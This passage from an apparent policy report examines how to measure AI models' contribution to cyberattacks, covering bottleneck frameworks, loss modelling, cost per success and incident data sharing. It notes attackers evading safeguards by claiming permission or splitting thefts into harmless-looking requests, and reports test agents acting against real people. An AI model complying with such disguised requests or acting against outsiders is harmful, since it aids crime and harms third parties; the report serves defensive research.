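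They then looked for the bottlenecks in each attack, meaning the stages that normally take a lot of time, money or expertise. They used records of past breaches and asked experts to compare how much each stage requires. They think the main danger is that a model could greatly reduce the time, money or expertise needed for one of these stages. They compare their method to measuring inflation with a basket of goods, with attacks in place of goods. Testers would measure how long a model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily it can repeat the attack on other targets.

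The model tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved only 11 of 50 puzzles, a result that is now out of date. It did best at staying hidden (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (about 6%). By September 2026, Irregular had found that GPT-6 Astra was better at exploiting flaws than at staying hidden. Irregular used different puzzles, so the percentages aren't comparable, but bottlenecks can clearly change as models improve.

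The framework has two weaknesses as a guide to criminal use of models. The misuse data came largely from known government-backed groups, whose needs differ from those of a thief selling passwords. Rodriguez and colleagues also published mainly success rates, which don't show how much cheaper a model makes an attack.

### From test scores to losses

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to convert test scores into money. Their project, led by the AI risk organisation SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It worked as follows:

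1. The researchers estimated how many attackers there would be without AI, how often each would try, how likely they would be to succeed and how much damage each success would do.
2. They chose tasks of increasing difficulty from two existing sets of tests.
3. Experts estimated how each number would change if attackers had a model that could complete a given task. They also gave a range for each estimate.
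4. A computer drew random values from those ranges many times and combined them into a distribution of yearly losses.

In the expected-harm formula discussed earlier, the chance of success is itself a product, because an attack fails if any essential step fails. Suppose the chances are 50% for getting in, 80% for establishing a foothold, 10% for lateral movement and 80% for getting the data out. The whole attack then succeeds 3.2% of the time. A model that makes both of the 80% steps certain raises this to 5%, while one that only raises lateral movement from 10% to 30% triples it to 9.6%. A modest score on a bottleneck step can therefore indicate a larger increase in successful attacks than a high score on an easy step.

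The calculations suggested that the best AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in amateur phishing. They showed no consistent difference in how much low-skill and high-skill attackers benefited.

These results depend heavily on who made the estimates. Nine human experts assessed one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, instructed to play five different security experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. Both the humans and the model assessed the ransomware scenario, and the humans' estimates of the increase in losses were much higher, by more than a factor of ten in some comparisons.

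In two scenarios, AI even reduced the estimated danger, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the original estimates. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the risk models are more useful for locating disagreements, since a critic can point to which estimate seems wrong.

### Making the tests more like crime

#### Cost and time

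GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy equally often, but GPT-6.2 Astra took about a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. Success rates alone don't capture this difference, which could decide whether an attack on a less valuable victim is worth trying.

A cheap model can also be useful despite a low success rate:

average cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

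AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that a long run on a cyber range costs $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At hypothetical success rates of 90% for Opus and 5% for DeepSeek, each success would cost about $94 with Opus and $24 with DeepSeek. DeepSeek fell far short of finishing The Last Ones, but on easier targets the price difference may help explain why Artex users favour DeepSeek's cheap models.

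Time still matters to thieves who use stolen API keys, even though they don't pay for computing. The keys eventually stop working, and an attack that takes 40 hours gives defenders more time to notice it than one that takes 15. The formula works best for attackers who can move on to thousands of other targets, and is less useful when one failed attempt would alert the victim.

#### Ordinary users and common tools

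Most criminals will use whatever scaffolding is easy to get, so testers should try models with popular coding agents and downloadable attack frameworks. The improvement between RAND's two studies suggests how much scaffolding could matter, but the second study used newer models as well as an agent instead of a chatbot. Testing the same model as a chatbot and as an agent would show how much of the improvement came from the agent.

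Testing a model with the best scaffolding that experts can build is sensible when deciding whether it will remain safe after release, because criminals will probably have something similar later. This is especially true of an open-weight model, which its developer can't withdraw. But such a test doesn't show what a beginner could do today, so it's worth also testing the model with the tools a beginner would have now.

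Trials with people are also slow. RAND published its trial in May 2026, four months after it ended, and by then agents could solve challenges that almost none of the participants had solved. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by keeping the human results as a baseline and running each new model on the same tasks, as RAND did. They would still need new participants to find out where people misdirect an agent or miss its mistakes.

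#### Stolen logins and stolen data

Tests of cyber capability often focus on exploiting software flaws. Anthropic argues that this is too narrow, because AI helps attackers throughout an attack. In one of its cases, an intruder got in through a flaw in a software provider's website, but Claude helped mainly with what came afterwards. It helped the intruder understand the provider's login systems, create tokens with more rights, and build tools to export data from thousands of customer organisations.

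A test could give a model a large collection of invented company files and some working logins, then measure how quickly it finds the most valuable records. The score wouldn't be much use as a warning sign by itself, because any good office assistant should do well and developers can't reasonably restrict every model that can search a database. The test would be more useful for estimating how much damage follows a break-in and for checking whether safeguards detect when ordinary-looking data work is part of a theft.

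#### Work inside a defended network

The attackers with the highest scores in Anthropic's study of banned accounts were using Claude inside victims' networks, although the scoring method may partly explain this. In real attacks, AI agents have often broken into a network and then failed to reach other machines. Tests should therefore record whether a model can continue after security software blocks it and how many alarms it sets off.

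Sperisen and colleagues recommend using active defenders, but acknowledge that this is expensive and that the result depends on the defenders' skill, so a model might fail against one team and succeed against another. Tests with automated defenders would be easier to repeat, and testers could at least subtract points for each alarm. Zero Energy included automated protection on its machines, but a real company's staff might have shut the intruder out long before 15 hours had passed.

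Realistic tests can also endanger people outside them. AISI gave some agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it, and in a few runs the agents took action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says it had resumed most testing by October, with tighter internet controls and live monitoring. A simulated internet would be safer, but testers would have to make it realistic enough for agents to behave as they would on the real one.

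#### What criminals already have

Criminals can already rent or copy many tools, so a fair test would give one group the tools and tutorials available to criminals and another group the same resources plus the model. A test can also compare the model working alone with an existing automated tool.

The problem with this approach is that the baseline keeps moving. Artex is now an existing tool, so a new model may add little to what Artex users can do. If each of three releases raises the success rate by half over the previous one, each increase may seem acceptable, but together they raise a success rate of 10% to about 34%. Testers can avoid this problem by reporting two comparisons, one with the tools available now and one with the tools available at a fixed date, such as the end of 2024.

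### Why a clean record proves little

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity involving Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable models, in the operations it described in September 2026. All the attackers used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. Anthropic says the newer models' safeguards greatly reduce their ability to carry out harmful tasks, which may well be part of the reason it found no such activity.

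But criminals may also have had less time with these models, or less access to them. Some may have used them undetected, and others may have found older models good enough. At least one group wanted a more powerful model, since the group that attacked thirty AI companies was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model. A lack of recorded misuse therefore doesn't show whether a model is safe, well guarded or not yet used by criminals.

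Investigating misuse also takes time. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, and the attacker whose logs OALABS recovered was using it the following year. OALABS published its findings in June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 came out that month, and AISI found it did about as well as Opus 4.5 on cyber ranges. By the time this misuse of Opus 4.5 was public, anyone could download a model of similar ability and run it without supervision.

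Across its tests, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The gap may widen again, because the open models AISI tested hadn't yet matched the sudden improvement that came with Mythos Preview. Still, a developer or government that waited for confirmed cases before acting could use up most of the time available to prepare.

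Tests can reveal abilities that criminals have little reason to use, as the PromptLock experiment did. A worrying result is a good reason to look for a particular kind of misuse and prepare for it, but it can't show how common that misuse will become.

### How developers decide on a release

Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as a set of if-then rules. If a model crosses a threshold of dangerous capability in tests, the developer has to apply certain safeguards. Puzzles and ranges provide most of the evidence about whether a model has crossed the threshold. Records of misuse help developers decide which dangers to test for and whether the safeguards work.

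OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and ten in a row ought to attract attention. OpenAI also monitors activity across conversations and, according to its safety documentation, has trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that seem risky.

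Anthropic has used its misuse data more directly. Guru and colleagues say the company has updated its detectors and now blocks some requests to its most capable models as they arrive, such as requests for ransomware or mass data theft. Security professionals can apply for access to riskier functions that have legitimate uses. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic studies the offensive abilities of its most capable model before releasing it more widely.

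Murray and colleagues point out that capability thresholds don't measure risk. A developer may know that its model has passed a threshold and has safeguards, but not how much harm the safeguards prevent. Retesting the model with the safeguards on would help, particularly if testers copied the attackers in recovered logs, who often claimed to have permission or split a theft into harmless-looking requests. A high refusal rate for openly malicious requests is weak evidence that a model would refuse these less obvious ones.

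### What shared incident data would add

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI developers and threat intelligence teams build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. Such a database could connect requests to breaches, which Verizon's data did not, and allow researchers to find out how often a model's help led to a successful attack.

The most useful entries would record the model and scaffolding, the stages where the attacker used them, how long each stage took, and what the victim lost. They should also cover failed attacks. Murray and colleagues say data on these is lacking because attackers seldom publicise them and victims may never notice them, and they name this gap as a major weakness of their baseline estimates. With enough of these records, researchers could check whether models that do better in a certain test go on to cause more of the kind of harm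 it covers.

Companies have reasons to resist releasing a dataset of their cases. Victims may fear embarrassment or lawsuits, developers may not want to publicize their failures, and criminals could learn which methods work. A version restricted to vetted researchers, with names removed and technical details delayed, would avoid some of these problems. Anthropic already shares intelligence about its cases with authorities and other companies when it considers this appropriate, but this doesn't give outside researchers a dataset to study.

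Even a good database would miss many attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. It would need to record how investigators discovered each case, so that readers don't mistake a shift to these models for a fall in attacks.
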